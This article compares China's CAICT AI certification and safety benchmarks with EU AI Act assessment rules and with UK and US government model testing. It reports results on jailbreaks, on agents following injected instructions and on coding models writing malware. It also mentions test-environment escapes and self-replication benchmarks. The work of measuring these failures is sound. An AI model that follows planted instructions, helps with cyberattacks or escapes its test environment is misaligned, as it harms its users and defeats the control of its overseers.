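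The 2026 amendment gives a public body a role in assessing some systems, but the company still pays the assessor. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs third-party assessment, the Commission's AI Office is usually responsible for that assessment. The Commission must delegate the work to a notified body, which the company pays directly, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The commercial tie between company and assessor would have been weaker if a public authority had collected the fees and paid the assessor.

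### Why the EU postponed the rules

It isn't clear whether any member state has designated a notified body under the Act yet. In March 2026, BSI's *AI Notified Body Fees for Conformity Assessment Activities* page still described the company as "working towards designation". Team-NB, an association of bodies that assess medical devices, warned in May that designation procedures might not start until early 2027. Many governments were also late in naming the two authorities the Act requires. By 17 June, only nine of the 27 member states had clearly named both, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act.

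The standards were also late, so in October 2025 the standards bodies adopted exceptional measures to have the key ones ready by the end of 2026. These included a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). According to a 2026 fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, the responsible committee had 18 publications and 35 still in development.

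The EU therefore changed the timetable. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, previously 2 August 2026, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the change to delays in preparing standards and setting up national assessment arrangements, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

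The new dates also give companies a reason to release systems sooner. If the stadium company puts its system on the market in November 2027, it won't need an assessment unless it substantially modifies the system later. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

Even with the delay, if designation starts in early 2027, countries will have less than a year to approve notified bodies, and those bodies will have to assess their first biometric systems in the same period. The shortage of notified bodies would matter less if the remaining standards were ready in time, because biometrics companies could then choose to assess themselves. Compulsory outside assessment of stand-alone AI, already limited to one category, could become rare.

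### Why general-purpose models fall outside

CAICT grades general-purpose models such as SenseTime's, but the EU procedure doesn't cover them. It applies to systems with a particular high-risk use, and a general-purpose model can have thousands of uses. If a company builds a recruitment tool on such a model, only the tool needs a conformity assessment, but the model's developer must agree in writing to give the toolmaker the information and technical access needed to comply.

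Developers of these models have separate duties, which the EU did not postpone. They must all document their models. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for severe risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Developers do this testing themselves or hire someone, and they need no certificate before release.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information from a developer, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious problem, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

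The Commission uses these powers to check compliance rather than rate products, so it gives a European company choosing between two language models nothing like a CAICT grade. CAICT can only refuse a certificate. A different agency is responsible for China's compulsory filing rules, which could keep a model off the market.

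## How do CAICT's safety tests compare with those of the UK and US institutes?

CAICT runs safety tests as well as certifying products. Some of these tests cover the same dangers that the UK and US government institutes study, especially the danger of models helping with cyberattacks. The institutes often get access to models before release, sometimes with the safeguards removed. CAICT has mostly published results for models that were already available, and it rarely discloses which model got which result.

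### The AI Safety Benchmark

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark with the AIIA in April 2024. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has followed it in his newsletter, ChinAI. The first round covered a fairly broad range of topics, including "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", which seem to concern whether a model's answers express a wish for power or hostility to people. Such questions are a weak test, because a model whose answers express no wish for power might still act to gain it when it works as an agent.

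CAICT then published new results every quarter. At the end of 2024 it tested nine multimodal models and seven language models against attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone inserts their own instructions into a model's input. The results for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination. Ding compared three Chinese safety benchmarks that summer and called CAICT's "the clear standout" for regularity, though he thought its scope had shrunk. The other two had not been updated in more than a year.

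In 2026 Ding wrote in ChinAI that he had been wrong because he had missed CAICT's detailed tests of coding models. His correction is fair, but it doesn't fully resolve his first complaint, because none of the later rounds he describes included the questions about power again.

### Fifteen coding models

The tests Ding had missed covered 15 open-source models that write software: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.AI) and two from DeepSeek. CAICT released ratings in July 2025 and the full results that November. It looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as writing malware. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, gives the main results for three kinds of task:

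| Task | What the model does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text-to-code | Writes a program from a description | Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts |
| Code-to-code | Rewrites an existing program | Models resisted malicious requests 53.7 percent of the time |
| Code-to-text | Explains a program in words | Models made errors, but CAICT saw less potential for misuse |

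In the text-to-code tests, 9.5 percent of outputs could have done real harm without any changes. When testers used more advanced prompts to get past the safeguards, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time. CAICT rated one model a "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high.

These are bad results for three of China's leading developers, and CAICT deserves credit for publishing them. But it anonymised most of the results, so a software company can't tell whether it is using one of the two high-risk models. Still, at least five of Alibaba's nine models must have been rated medium or high risk, because 11 of the 15 models received those ratings and only six came from DeepSeek and Zhipu.

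The 32.7 percent figure is also hard to interpret because there was no control group working without AI. Someone with no expertise can find some attack code with a search engine, so the figure alone doesn't show how much the models added.

Chinese developers give buyers little safety information. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that could be matched to a specific model, and only nine had one by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested more models privately. With so few published results, CAICT may hold some of the best safety data on Chinese models, which makes the anonymity a bigger problem for buyers.

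### The 2026 round

In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register models and products for a new round of safety evaluations. It planned to test them in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results. Ding lists five categories, with an example from each:

- internal safety, including the safety of coding models
- platforms, including the trustworthiness of systems for developing large models
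- applications, including AI smartphones
- AI used for security, including agents that automate security work
- infrastructure, including a measure of how autonomously AI writes code.

The list mixes safety with security because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both. An agent that automates security work could pass its test by doing that work well, but this would be weak evidence that the agent itself is safe.

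Certificates may also change which models CAICT tests. Anyone can download an open-source model, so CAICT could have run its 2025 coding tests without the developers' cooperation. But a company that expects a "high risk" rating has little reason to apply for a certificate, so the 2026 round could easily produce better results than the 2025 tests even if Chinese models have not become any safer.

CAICT will soon have competition from within its own ministry, MIIT. In July 2026, another MIIT centre began recruiting companies and experts to build a separate safety benchmark, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). It will cover 31 risks, the same number as the national standard for generative AI. The centre said that existing frameworks don't meet the need. CAICT's benchmark is one of those frameworks, though the centre didn't single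 it out.

### How the British and American institutes work

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of NIST, which belongs to the Department of Commerce. Both employ their own technical staff and are publicly funded, so neither depends on fees from the companies it tests.

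No law requires developers to let either institute test a model before release, so they do it under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 CAISI signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier partnerships that it had renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release, and evaluators from other parts of government can take part, including in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

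Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or absent safeguards, which lets it test what the models can do. CAICT's refusal rates measure the safeguards. When a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the tester doesn't learn what it could do for someone who got past them. For open-source models, measuring that ability is arguably more important than measuring refusals, since users can remove the safeguards themselves.

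Neither institute issues a certificate or sets a pass mark. UK AISI wrote in a 2024 account of its approach that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe". The developer gets the findings and decides whether to release the model. A bad result therefore has no automatic consequence, and in this respect the institutes are no stricter than CAICT.

### What the institutes found

In April 2026, for example, UK AISI published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The institute gave the model a series of security challenges, then had it attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16.

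The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company. But UK AISI reports which model it tested, what the model had to do and how far it got, whereas a CAICT rating of "medium risk" means little without the threshold behind it.

In its best-known evaluation of Chinese models, in September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It downloaded the DeepSeek models and ran them on its own machines. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working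 on.

CAICT and CAISI both found that leading Chinese models had weak safeguards against misuse in 2025. They used different models and prompts, so their percentages can't be compared directly. But their agreement is better evidence than either test alone, because a Chinese state institute and an American one had opposite reasons to bias the result.

### Frontier risks or domestic values?

CAICT wrote in its November 2025 report that Chinese and foreign benchmarks use similar methods but focus on different subjects. It said foreign tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests emphasise compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

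Some of CAICT's work fits this description. With Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, CAICT examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model produces before it answers. It found that 6 percent of these reasoning processes involved sensitive categories and called this a new type of content security risk.

The coding tests, however, have nothing to do with Chinese values. They check whether a model helps a novice write malware, and UK AISI or CAISI could have run the same test. Foreign tests can cover political content too. In its DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI measured how often models repeated what it considered misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's did so about four times as often as the American ones. China's national standard, by contrast, checks whether a model departs from official values.

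The contrast is clearer on loss of control, the danger that an AI system acts against its operators and they can't stop it. CAICT ranks risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. It gives high priority to severe risks that already appear in current systems. It gives medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, because they are likely but less severe. It gives medium-to-low priority to loss of control, which it considers extremely severe but unlikely in the near term. CAICT adds that loss of control needs long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

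This is a sensible way to decide where inspectors should spend their time this year, but it works less well for deciding what to test, since testing is how an institute would find out that an unlikely risk had become likely. UK AISI has taken the other approach. In 2025 it published RepliBench, which tests for the abilities a model would need to copy itself to other computers without permission.

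CAICT's ranking may also be out of date. The escapes from test environments that Anthropic reported before the White House accord fell far short of a permanent loss of control, but they make "unlikely in the near term" harder to defend. Other Chinese bodies now give the risk more weight. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, makes preventing loss of control one of its five principles. It warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself and might develop faster than people can foresee or control.

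CAICT's report also leaves out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Concordia AI found this surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed those risks.

The British and American institutes have narrowed their focus. When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. CAISI's agreements are about national security and are partly meant to help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". Neither institute would tell a bank whether a lending model treats women fairly, whereas fairness is at least a stated aim of CAICT's Trustworthy AI programme.

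### Who do the testers answer to?

All three bodies answer to governments that want their own AI companies to succeed. CAICT's government ties extend to its safety research. Its 2025 safety governance report had four authors, who came from CAICT, the AIIA, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, according to ChinAI.

UK AISI's parent department is also responsible for attracting AI investment. On the day it announced the institute's new name, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how the company's AI could improve public services. The department was therefore seeking a supplier whose models its own institute tests. Both institutes also depend on developers' goodwill, because a company that disliked a published result could refuse access next time.

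The conflict is clearest when CAISI tests Chinese models. After the DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Lutnick has also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the US government. Congress has a stake in such findings too. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns of a repeat of Huawei's spread through American networks and recommends that the United States "Build the American Alternative".

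This doesn't make CAISI's numbers wrong. DeepSeek's models are open, so other laboratories can repeat the tests, and CAICT's results on Chinese coding models make the overall finding more believable. The greater worry is selective publication, because each body has been more discreet about its own country's companies. CAISI named the Chinese models that did badly but has kept most of its 40 or more evaluations private. CAICT published poor results for Chinese models but withheld most of the names.

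### China's counterpart to the institutes

China has no single government laboratory like UK AISI. Its official counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 around the Paris AI summit. Its members include CAICT, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the association as a coalition whose main job was to represent China in international discussions. It did not have a large testing staff of its own.

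CAICT brings this coalition a working test programme and the contacts to get companies to take part, both of which the association lacks. CAICT's leaders also seem to have a public role. In July 2025 the association hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned there that people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction. The speaker was almost certainly Yu. CAICT's published tests do not yet reflect that warning.

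The association has not brought China into joint testing with Britain and the United States, whose institutes helped found an international network in 2024 without China. Two CAICT researchers, Guo Sumin and Hu Naying, contributed to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, which a committee of the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-run forum, published in November 2025. The paper objects that only a small group of countries takes part in cross-border evaluations of frontier models. It proposes shared evaluation tools and testing platforms under the United Nations, along with emergency procedures that could include halting a model's deployment.

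In November 2026, the committee released a follow-up on frontier risks and how countries might govern them together. Zeng Yi, who presented it, said it identifies the main gaps in governance and recommends closer coordination, People's Daily reported. At the same conference, Hu said international governance needs standards bodies to write technical rules and forums like the conference to build consensus (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *让AI走向开放，让治理跟上发展*).

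If CAICT, UK AISI and CAISI ran the same tests on the same open-source models and published the scores by name, outsiders could see whether their results agreed. None of the three would need access to another country's unreleased models.
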